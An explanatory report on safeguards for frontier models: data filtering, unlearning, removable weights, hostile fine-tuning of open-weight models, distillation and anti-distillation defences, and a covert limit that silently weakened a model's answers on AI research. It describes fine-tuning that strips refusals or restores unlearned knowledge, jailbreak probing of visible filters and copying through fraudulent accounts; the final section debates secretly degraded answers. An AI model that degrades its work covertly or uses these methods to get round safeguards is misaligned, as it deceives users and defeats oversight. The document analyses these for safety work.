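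Finding a flaw in source code is close to debugging, which programming models practise a great deal. Turning the flaw into an attack requires techniques for getting past a program's defences, and ordinary programming gives much less practice with those. That would explain why the ability to find flaws returned first. But Anthropic compared two different models, and a proper test would need two copies of the same model, one with cyber training and one without. Still, Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on several general tests, so a difference in general ability probably doesn't fully explain the remaining gap.

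OpenAI had run something like the reverse experiment, adding hacking practice to see how much it helped. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss, a model OpenAI was about to release with open weights, on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. Its scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and it still couldn't complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early, problems that have little to do with hacking.

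Leaving out the practice would have withheld very little from a model at that level, because it was limited by weak general ability. Practice may matter more for a model like Opus 5, which can already complete a long attack. In both cases, though, cyber skill depended heavily on general ability, which developers are working hard to increase, so leaving out practice seems to delay a skill for a few months. Besides leaving out practice, Anthropic gave Opus 5 most of Fable 5's cyber filters.

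### Filtering the training data

Keeping dangerous skills out of a model may work better in biology. Much of the dangerous knowledge there consists of specific laboratory findings, such as which reagents and conditions work, and a model learns these from particular documents. The AI company Thinking Machines, which publishes its models' weights, suspects that a model can't easily work out such findings through general reasoning. If so, the company argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a developer could leave those documents out of the training data without much effect on ordinary use.

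O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea by training models from scratch with and without the relevant documents. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The filter worked as follows:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons.
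2. A program searched every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data.
3. A small classifier examined the remaining documents and rejected those that seemed to contain hazardous knowledge. The strictest version of the filter skipped this step and rejected them all.

The strictest version of the filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set and 9.36% of those in a smaller set used in the last phase. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the models.

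To measure what the models knew, the researchers started from a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general tests covering subjects such as law, history and common sense.

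The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on text about the removed subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models treated with the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either.

This attack is small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two high-end graphics chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands. They expect the training text to be harder to get. The dataset in their attack came from a project that cost over $200,000 and deliberately kept to fairly harmless material. Someone building a weapon would need dangerous material and experts who could recognise it, both of which a state could presumably find.

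An attacker may not need to retrain the model. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to read and use them, so a filtered model with a web search tool can look up much of what it is missing. O'Brien and colleagues answer that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model. That is a good answer for a single fact, but it is less reassuring for a model that can collect and combine findings from hundreds of papers, which would save a person a great deal of work.

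The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. It could train one model without the hazardous knowledge and connect it to a library of the missing material only for vetted users. The public and restricted versions would share weights, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do, but a jailbreak of the public version would uncover much less hazardous knowledge.

Filtering also removes a lot of harmless text. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), when the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it rejects are hazardous. The general tests showed no damage, but they are unlikely to reveal a loss of specialised knowledge in fields such as vaccine research. O'Brien and colleagues accept that filtering could have effects that standard tests don't measure.

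OpenAI had less success with a milder approach. Before training gpt-oss, it cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues later compared the model with o4-mini, which does about as well on general tests but was trained without the same cut. They first trained both models to stop refusing harmful requests, and found that the cut had no substantial effect on biology scores. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset leaves most facts in it. If forty papers describe a finding, about twenty will remain. The result suggests that a company can't claim much for reducing biology data unless it shows that the model knows less.

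O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing biology with false biology, on the theory that this would make a model harder to retrain than leaving the gap would. It didn't work. Training on the false documents often raised the models' scores, perhaps because it made them more familiar with the subject and so better at guessing.

Filtering is harder for cybersecurity because much of it is ordinary programming knowledge. A developer could remove hacking manuals from the training data, but the Opus 5 results suggest that a model that understands memory management and can debug a browser already knows much of what hacking requires. Filtering may eventually stop working for biology too. Thinking Machines acknowledges that a capable enough model might work out the missing knowledge from what remains.

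### Training a finished model to forget

Unlearning needs two collections of text. The forget set covers the subject that the developer wants to remove, and the retain set represents what the model should still be able to do. In circuit breaking, the method that O'Brien and colleagues compared with their filters, training adjusts the model to make a quantity like this one as small as possible:

L = a · max(0, cos(h′(f), h(f))) + b · ‖h′(r) − h(r)‖

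Here f is a passage from the forget set and r is a passage from the retain set. For a given passage, h is the original model's activations and h′ is the activations of the model being trained. The numbers a and b set the balance between the two terms.

The cosine in the first term, the forget term, is 1 when the new activations point in the same direction as the old ones and 0 when they are at right angles. Training pushes it towards 0, which scrambles the way the model processes the dangerous subject. The retain term measures how far the activations on harmless text have moved, and keeping it small protects the model's other abilities. The model gets worse at unrelated things if a is too large, and keeps the dangerous knowledge if b is too large.

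Unlearning is attractive because a developer can apply it to an existing model without repeating pretraining. Circuit breaking did about as well as filtering under ordinary questioning and prompt-based attacks, but much worse once the researchers changed the weights. Even benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology quickly undid it.

This weakness was familiar by 2024. Several groups had recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge by retraining models briefly, rephrasing questions or using jailbreaks, and the safeguards of that period generally failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Research from 2023 offered an explanation. Fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves the abilities themselves in place, so a little more fine-tuning can remove the wrapper. A model that never saw the material has nothing underneath to uncover. (Distilling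 an unlearned model into a fresh one is an attempt to get the same benefit afterwards.)

Circuit breaking does have one advantage over filtering. Because it disrupts how the model processes the subject, the model also does badly when the answer is in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues tried attacks one at a time, combining the two methods gave the best overall protection. But no defence, including the combination, held when they fine-tuned a model and then supplied the relevant text.

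Unlearning can still be a useful extra safeguard for a company that hosts its own model and doesn't let customers change it. It is a poor basis for a downloadable version, since people routinely fine-tune such models and could restore the knowledge without meaning to.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filtering depends on labelling documents correctly, and in hundreds of millions of documents some dangerous ones will slip through. Shilov and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, use a method that tolerates such mistakes better. They train on the dangerous text but steer what the model learns from it into a small part of the network, which they later delete.

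The method reserves a few components in every layer for the dangerous subject. The main experiment reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. For each passage, training computes a gradient, a set of small corrections to the weights. If the passage is labeled dangerous, the method applies these corrections only to the reserved weights. If it is clearly harmless, the method switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other passages train the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

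The researchers first tried this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, to imitate a classifier that had missed them. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model with 965,000 tokens of Spanish in its training data. This is equivalent to about 0.7% of the missed text leaking into the rest of the network, whereas a data filter that missed the same text would have let all of it through. The labelled examples seem to train the reserved weights to handle Spanish, so that unlabelled Spanish then mostly changes those weights too. The leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

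A second experiment removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. For a given level of general knowledge, the model lost more biology than models trained on filtered data. It needed about 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance. Retraining it to know as much biology as an unfiltered model took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same amount as for a model trained with a strict data filter. A model treated with RMU, a well-known unlearning method, needed only 13 million.

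These models are very small. The one trained on Wikipedia was about a twenty-seventh the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. Models this small are too weak for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities, so Shilov and colleagues measured how well the models predicted biology text. The researchers expect that users could still supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, as with filtering.

If the method worked at full scale, a company could use one training run to produce a complete model for vetted users and, after the deletion, a public model without the dangerous knowledge. Unlike with Fable 5, someone who jailbroke or stole the public model would not get that knowledge, though the company would still have to guard the complete model. It is less clear whether the method could separate hacking from programming, since deleting the weights for hacking might also damage the model's ability to program.

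### Hostile fine-tuning of downloadable models

Before publishing a model's weights, a company can test how dangerous others could make the model. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods.

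Further training that rewarded compliance easily removed the refusals. The model then refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Trained refusals can therefore make a hosted model safer, but they do little to restrict someone who is willing to retrain a downloadable one.

The researchers next tried to make the model better at biology by training it on specialist data and having it practise searching the web. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer questions and partly because it had become more capable. In OpenAI's own biology tests, it still did worse than the company's o3 model on all but one, which it won by one point. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It never matched human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

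According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers concluded that even this version fell short of "High" capability in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, a model at that level would give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The test was demanding, since few attackers have OpenAI's expertise or equipment. But the researchers did not try further pretraining the model on the biology documents that had been filtered out, which they acknowledge might have added more capability. They also compared their fine-tuned model with other open-weight models that they had not fine-tuned, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

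Thinking Machines ran a similar test in 2026 on its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It fine-tuned them to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what existing open-weight models could give. The test was less severe than OpenAI's, because Thinking Machines describes removing the models' refusals but not training them to be better at the dangerous tasks.

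Neither model was among the most capable of its time, so both companies could conclude that publishing it would add little risk. Their tests are weaker evidence for a developer that starts with a much stronger model and wants to publish a safely weakened version, which is the harder problem Meta could face with Muse Spark 1.2. OpenAI's researchers also pointed out that if each release is compared only with what people can already download, a series of releases could each be only slightly more dangerous than the last and together reach a level that nobody would have accepted in one step.

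Thinking Machines suggests an intermediate stage, in which customers fine-tune a model through the company's service while the company keeps the weights. The company could then watch for misuse and withdraw access, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights. It still couldn't rely on unlearning alone, because an ordinary customer's fine-tuning could accidentally reverse the unlearning.

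## What is lost when the public gets a smaller copy of a larger model?

A company can keep its strongest model private and release a smaller one trained to imitate it. Fable 5 has its full set of abilities behind a filter, but a smaller copy never acquires all of the larger model's abilities. The company has little control over which abilities become weaker, and customers also lose some performance on harmless work.

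### How a small model learns from a large one

Ordinary pretraining raises the probability that a model gives to the word that actually came next in a passage. In distillation, a larger model called the teacher reads the same passage and gives a probability for every possible next word. Training then adjusts the smaller model, the student, to match those probabilities. Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024), on a family of small downloadable models, gives the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

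L = −Σ P_T(x | c) · log P_S(x | c)

Here c is the text so far and x is a possible next word (strictly, a token). P_T is the teacher's probability for that word, P_S is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the text so far is "She put the cup on the", and only three words can follow:

| Next word | Teacher | Student before training | Student after some training |
|---|---|---|---|
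| table | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| desk | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| floor | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Loss | 0.80 (the minimum) | 1.00 | 0.82 |

If the sentence in the training data ended in "desk", ordinary training would push the student towards "desk" alone. The teacher's probabilities also show that "table" is more likely and "floor" is possible, so the student can learn more from each passage. Developers often mix the two signals. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss that is (1 − α) times the ordinary one plus α times a measure of how far the student is from the teacher, with α between 0 and 1.

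Storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the training text, takes a lot of space. Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, found that a student model may need very few of them. With pairs of Qwen3 models, keeping probabilities for only the teacher's 15 most likely tokens, out of a vocabulary of 150,000, did not lower the student's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. In another model family, students trained on so few probabilities stopped marking where their reasoning ended.

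Outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's full probabilities, but they can still train a student on the text the model writes.

### Which public models are smaller copies?

*The Llama 4 herd* (Meta, 2025) describes a clear case. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which it had trained partly on the predictions of Llama 4 Behemoth, an unreleased model that was still in training. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters, with 288 billion active for any one token, while Maverick had 400 billion, with 17 billion active. The training loss combined Behemoth's probabilities with the actual next words, and Meta changed the balance between them as training went on.

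Meta never released Behemoth, the larger teacher model. *Llama 4*, a page of technical notes on the model family, attributes this to poor performance. If that is right, the public got only the smaller student model for reasons unrelated to safety.

Google confirmed in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that it uses distillation for models of "Flash size and below", as it had for the Gemini 1.5 series. It also offered customers the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes two confirmed cases among small downloadable models. Meta made the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 by cutting parts out of a Llama 3.1 model and then distilling, and Google trained two Gemma 2 models on a larger teacher's predictions.

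For 2026, the confirmation is more general. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company wrote that leading developers "routinely distill their own models" into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, but it didn't name any. He and colleagues, several of whom work at Meta, cite a 2026 report by Meta's superintelligence lab as an example of distillation in current practice, also without naming the teacher or student. For the following models, distillation from a larger one is only an inference:

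- **Gemini 3 Flash.** Google describes it in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) as "built off of the Gemini 3 Pro reasoning foundation", which could mean distillation or something else.
- **Gemini 3.5 Flash.** Google released it before the larger 3.5 Pro, which was still unreleased when The Decoder covered three further Flash models. It would be easy to assume that the public had a small copy of a hidden 3.5 Pro. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) gives Gemini 3 Flash as the basis, and Google has not disclosed the training methods, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*.
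- **Gemma 4.** Google describes its pretraining only as similar to Gemma 3's.
- **GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna.** OpenAI ranks them below GPT-5.6 Sol in capability, as Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* explains. A ranking doesn't show that OpenAI trained the weaker models from the stronger one.

A small public model is not always a copy of a larger one. Fortune reported that Meta described Muse Spark as "small and fast by design" and used it to test an architecture and training method before building larger models.

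### What shrinks and what carries over

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on the same tests for models of several sizes. The largest has 31 billion parameters and the smallest, E2B, has the equivalent of 2.3 billion. Google hasn't said that it trained the smaller models to copy the largest, so the scores show the effect of size within one family but can't isolate the effect of copying.

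| Test | What the model has to do | 31B | 12B | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow simple instructions | 98.9 | 97.2 | 94.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer academic questions | 85.2 | 77.2 | 60.0 |
| AIME 2026 | Solve competition mathematics | 89.2 | 77.5 | 37.5 |
| MRCR v2, 128k | Retrieve the right items from a very long text | 66.4 | 43.4 | 19.1 |
| Terminal Bench Hard | Complete hard tasks on a command line | 36.0 | 18.0 | 3.0 |

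E2B gets about 70% of the largest model's score on academic questions but only 8% of its score on the command-line tasks. The IFEval scores probably overstate how well the small models follow instructions, because all of them are close to the maximum. On IFBench, another test of following instructions, the 31B model scored 76.0 and E2B scored 38.0.

Much of a gap like this may not show in ordinary conversation. On Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers, Gemma 4 31B had a rating of 1451 in June 2026, against 1508 for Fable 5. That 57-point difference implies that people would prefer Fable 5's answer only about 58% of the time. Someone who mostly asks short questions might hardly notice that they had the weaker model, but they would notice if they gave it a day's worth of programming.

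Distillation also affects which abilities a small model acquires. He and colleagues took a 1-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 60 billion more, with and without a 7-billion-parameter teacher. Compared with training without the teacher, standard distillation raised the model's score on school mathematics problems from 40.4% to 57.8% but lowered its score on TriviaQA, a test of recalling facts, from 56.7% to 53.9%.

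The researchers traced the difference to the teacher's confidence. The teacher was usually confident about the next step in a calculation but often uncertain about an obscure fact, and the student had already learned most of the facts the teacher was confident about. For the most uncertain facts, distillation pushed the student towards the right answer only about half as strongly as ordinary training would have. The loss of factual recall isn't inevitable, though. When the researchers distilled into a student from the start of its training, moderate distillation improved both abilities. Using the teacher only where it was confident, and ordinary training elsewhere, cut the average loss of recall to one percentage point, and that remaining loss disappeared after post-training.

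A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. The 7-billion-parameter teacher generally produced better students than one with 13 billion, and *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier findings that too wide a gap between teacher and student makes the student worse. A company with a very large internal model might therefore get a better public model by distilling from a model between the two in size.

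If these patterns hold for much larger models, small size would be an uneven safeguard. A small model would be worse at the long command-line tasks that a cyberattack involves, and it might lack some of the obscure facts that matter for biological weapons. But distillation would help it keep its ability to reason, and each generation of small models is stronger than the last. E2B roughly matches the 27-billion-parameter model from the previous Gemma generation, helped by a new mode that lets it reason before answering.

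Google and Meta give cost and speed as the main reasons for their smaller models. Google lists lower serving costs as a benefit of distillation in Gemini 2.5, and Meta noted that Maverick can run on a single server. In compressed form, Gemma 4 E2B takes up 0.8 GB of memory, compared with 19.2 GB for the 31B model. Engadget's *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash rivals 'large flagship models' for coding* (2026) described 3.5 Flash as trading some deep reasoning for speed and a lower price.

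Google also restricts access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which it made by tuning the public 3.5 Flash for security work. Google evidently didn't consider the Flash model's small size enough protection.

### Unlearning before distilling

A developer can use distillation more deliberately for safety by first training the teacher to forget a dangerous subject. Unlearning alone is fragile because a little fine-tuning restores the knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a student would inherit the knowledge along with the teacher's behaviour.

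Researchers trained a model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. They trained a second model of the same size only on the English, and trained the bilingual model to match its outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model recovered its Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to match the English-only model's outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model had kept traces of Korean in its weights that no longer showed in its outputs, and training a new model to match the outputs did not transfer those traces.

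A developer who already had a perfectly filtered model wouldn't need this process, so the researchers next used ordinary unlearning methods to produce the teacher. Students distilled from these teachers resisted fine-tuning much better than the teachers did, in some cases almost as well as models trained on filtered data. How well the students resisted depended on how well the unlearning had worked. In a second set of experiments, the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The best method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on the skills to be kept and 1.3% on the skills to be removed. With RMU, the figures were 62% and 6.8%, and the student was easier to retrain.

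Because training a fresh student is expensive, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

θ′ = (1 − α) · θ + α · β · N

Here θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0 the weights don't change, and with both α and β at 1 they become completely random. The researchers then trained the damaged model to match the undamaged one, usually until it regained at least 95% of the undamaged model's performance on the skills to keep. More damage made the dangerous skill harder to restore but took longer to repair. At its strongest, the method made the skill as hard to restore as it was in a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing power of that retraining and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

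In a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity from Gemma 2 2B. They tried seven kinds of fine-tuning attack and found that the method slowed relearning in both subjects. But the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and some other unlearning methods had a similar trade-off between resisting relearning and keeping general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining.

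A company that already plans to distil a public model could apply unlearning to the teacher first at little extra cost. The evidence for doing so is still thin at the scale of such a model, because the largest model in the experiments had about 2 billion parameters and the students were as large as their teachers. The student stays ignorant of the forbidden subject because it learns only from the teacher's predictions, which are uninformative on that subject. If a developer also trained the student to predict the next word in unfiltered documents, as the combined loss allows, it could learn the dangerous material directly from the text.

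### When rivals do the copying

Anyone who can use a public model can also collect its answers and train another model on them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

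Anthropic based the accusations on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Fortune (2026) asked where the line is between such copying and standard industry practice. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger effort involving almost 29 million exchanges, the Center for AI Safety reported that summer.

Copying can help a rival catch up cheaply, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that distillation can't directly advance the state of the art, because it needs an existing teacher model. The filters on a public version limit what a copier can collect. Someone copying Fable 5 would get Opus 4.8's answers to most questions about exploits. They could still collect Fable 5's answers on programming and long tasks, which were among the main targets of the campaigns in February. Opus 5 became much better at hacking without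 any cyber training, so a student model that learned to program from Fable 5 might also gain some hacking ability, without Anthropic's filters.

One common defence is to show users a summary of the model's reasoning, because the full text would give a student model a worked example of every step. Anthropic's account suggests that copiers value this text. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. But *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) presents a way to distil reasoning from a model's public answers alone, so hiding the reasoning is at best a partial defence. It also removes one way for honest users to check how the model reached its answer.

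Distillation classifiers detect suspicious patterns of use. A single request for careful data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. On Fable 5, Anthropic applies the usual fallback to a weaker model when its distillation classifier flags a request. Honest customers with large, repetitive workloads could also trigger the classifier. The fallback notice may help people who are trying to copy the model, because they can discard the weaker model's answers.

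Anthropic has also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups because copiers had often exploited those routes. Honest applicants therefore face more checks too. It is hard to judge how well these measures work. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but only after millions of exchanges. The fallback rate it published for Fable 5 covers all the classifiers together, and it doesn't show how much copying the distillation classifier catches or what share of honest requests it flags.

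*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) uses an economic model to show how a company that can't detect copying could sell a smaller copy of its own AI model. The smaller model would attract customers who had not bought the original, and any rival selling a distilled model would have to compete with both of the company's models.

A company can also alter the answers themselves. In antidistillation sampling, the developer changes how the model chooses each word so that its text is less useful for training. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) writes the altered probability of a next word x as:

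p′(x) = (1/Z) · exp((1/τ) · log p(x) + λ · Δ(x))

The original probability is p(x), and τ is the usual setting for how random the model's output is. Δ(x) is calculated using a small stand-in for the copier's student, and is higher for words that would be worse for the student to learn from. The developer sets the strength of the effect with λ, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their Δ values are 0 and 1. With τ at 1 and λ at 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.48 and 0.52, so the second word is now slightly more likely than the first. This does no harm if both words are good, but the second could be a mistake in a calculation.

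In the experiments in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), students trained on the altered text did significantly worse than students trained on ordinary text from a teacher of the same accuracy. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) found that the teacher's answers also get worse as λ rises, though the student's get worse faster, and that the altered text often contains noisy fragments. The method also requires running the stand-in model twice for every token. The protection may not last. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a copier can largely overcome such defences by training the student further after it has learned from the altered text.

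*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a way to hinder copying without making answers worse for honest users. Normally, fifty accounts that ask the same question receive fifty independent answers. The method links the random choices behind those answers, so that each account still gets answers with exactly the usual probabilities but the combined collection is less varied. A student model trained on the collection then learns less, and adding accounts helps the copier less than it otherwise would. The method wouldn't hinder someone copying through a single account, although a classifier should be able to spot that much traffic from one account more easily.

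## What happened when a company weakened answers without telling users?

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it promised in its announcement to tell users about every fallback to Opus 4.8. The announcement did not mention the hidden limit on frontier AI work, an omission that *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls "quite misleading". Anthropic disclosed the limit only on page 13 of the 319-page system card, where it also said that users would not be able to see when the limit applied.

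Willison (2026) quoted the original passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic gave the examples of building pretraining systems, building infrastructure to spread training over many machines, and designing AI chips. It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Despite those small percentages, the limit could still affect a large share of requests from the few organisations involved. It would affect about 30% of their requests if they sent 0.1% of all traffic, or about 3% if they were heavy users who sent 1%.

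### Three ways to weaken an answer

Under this policy, Fable 5 itself would answer a flagged request, but less well than it could. Anthropic named three methods of doing this, all well-known techniques with other uses.

The simplest method is prompt modification, in which the company's software changes the user's request before the model processes it. It might add an instruction to give only general advice. The user sees the answer but not the change to the request.

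A steering vector changes the model's internal activity instead of the text. As the model processes a request, the software adds a list of numbers to the activations in one or more of its layers:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of original activations, v is the steering vector and α sets how strongly to apply it. A developer can find v by running the model on two sets of examples, such as careful and careless solutions to the same problems, averaging the activations for each set and subtracting one average from the other. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but in a three-number example, if h is (2.0, 1.0, 0.5), v is (−1, 0, 1) and α is 0.4, the later layers receive (1.6, 1.0, 0.9). A small α may make answers slightly worse, while a large one can make them incoherent.

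Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones alone. In its most common form, the model uses an adjusted table of weights:

W′ = W + BA

W is one of the model's original tables, and B and A are two much smaller tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has only eight columns and A has only eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. A developer could train B and A on mediocre answers about building language models, then add their product to W only when a classifier flags a request.

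A company can turn any of these methods on or off for each request, so it doesn't need a separate weakened model. Prompt modification is probably the easiest to discover because, unlike the other two methods, it adds an instruction that a user might get the model to repeat.

### The protest and the reversal

The passage drew protests within hours of the launch. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models "in an under the table fashion". Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that the limit would hamper people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Apart from the charge of deceiving users, some critics accused Anthropic of protecting a monopoly.

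Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told reporters. The limit would now work like Fable 5's other filters, with a fallback or refusal visible to users.

Anthropic kept the restriction. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that the company also defended it on national security grounds, saying it didn't want Claude to help adversaries optimise their chips. Willison welcomed the notices but thought Anthropic should drop the whole category of refusals.

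On 11 June, Anthropic replaced the passage in the system card and recorded the edit in a changelog. That section of the revised version, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), describes only the visible fallback. Readers who want the original wording, including the 0.03% estimate, now have to find it in a critic's quotation.

### The case for hiding the limit

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard can cover a narrower range of requests, which let it ship the model quickly with very few false positives.

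The first part of this argument is sound. An attacker can use a fallback notice to learn whether the filter caught a request, then reword it and try again, gradually working out where the boundary lies. The UK AI Security Institute had published an automated method, boundary-point jailbreaking, that uses this signal to improve its prompts. An attacker who always receives a plausible answer from Fable 5 has to judge whether that answer is worse than it should be, which is much slower. The company can therefore set a narrower safety margin than it does around a visible filter.

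One LessWrong commenter thought that Chinese developers would need only a few hours to work out the pattern. Another replied that this would be hard for anyone who had never seen Fable 5's full-strength work on AI research, which seems right. But Anthropic had announced that the limit existed, so a rival could have avoided it by using another company's model for this work, without working out where the limit applied.

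Anthropic warned that the change would cause more false positives, and a commenter on the LessWrong post soon reported one. The commenter had asked Fable 5 to check and repair some doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, and was switched to Opus 4.8. The commenter said the work was so good that they would not have known about the switch without the notice.

The increase in false positives may have been temporary. By September 2026, Anthropic listed frontier model development among the three categories in which its classifiers had the lowest false positive rates, though it gave no figures. It had also begun charging for requests that these classifiers blocked before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Probing a visible filter therefore costs money, which deters some of what secrecy was supposed to prevent. On this evidence, hiding the limit saved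 Anthropic time at launch, but a visible limit was workable within a few months.

The LessWrong post raises a harder question for Anthropic. If hidden limits resist jailbreaks better, why not use them for hacking and biological weapons, where a successful jailbreak would presumably do more harm? One good reason is that a hidden limit can dangerously mislead honest users. If someone asked Fable 5 to look for flaws in a hospital's software and it deliberately did a poor search, they might conclude that the software was safe. But a misleading answer can also do damage in AI research.

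### What a hidden limit does to honest users

Suppose a university researcher asks Fable 5 for code that splits a training run across 64 chips, and the code runs at half the expected speed. The cause could be the researcher's instructions, an ordinary mistake by the model, or the limit. Without a fallback notice, the researcher might spend days looking for the fault in the wrong place instead of switching to another model at once.

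Users can't report a false positive they don't know about. Complaints about earlier filters helped Anthropic make them more precise, and the LessWrong post argues that a hidden limit would cut off this feedback. The company could also widen a hidden limit gradually, since users might notice that answers had become worse but would not know why.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi accepts that Anthropic was trying to affect as few users as possible, but argues that hiding the limit had the opposite effect, because suspicion would reach far more people than the limit did. If people worry about 3% of queries, it hardly helps that the company interferes with only 0.03%. Zvi would prefer a visible fallback even if it caught ten times as many requests, because at worst users would get an answer they knew came from Opus 4.8. This is a persuasive reply to Anthropic's claim that the limit was narrow,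 which is based only on the requests that the limit changes.

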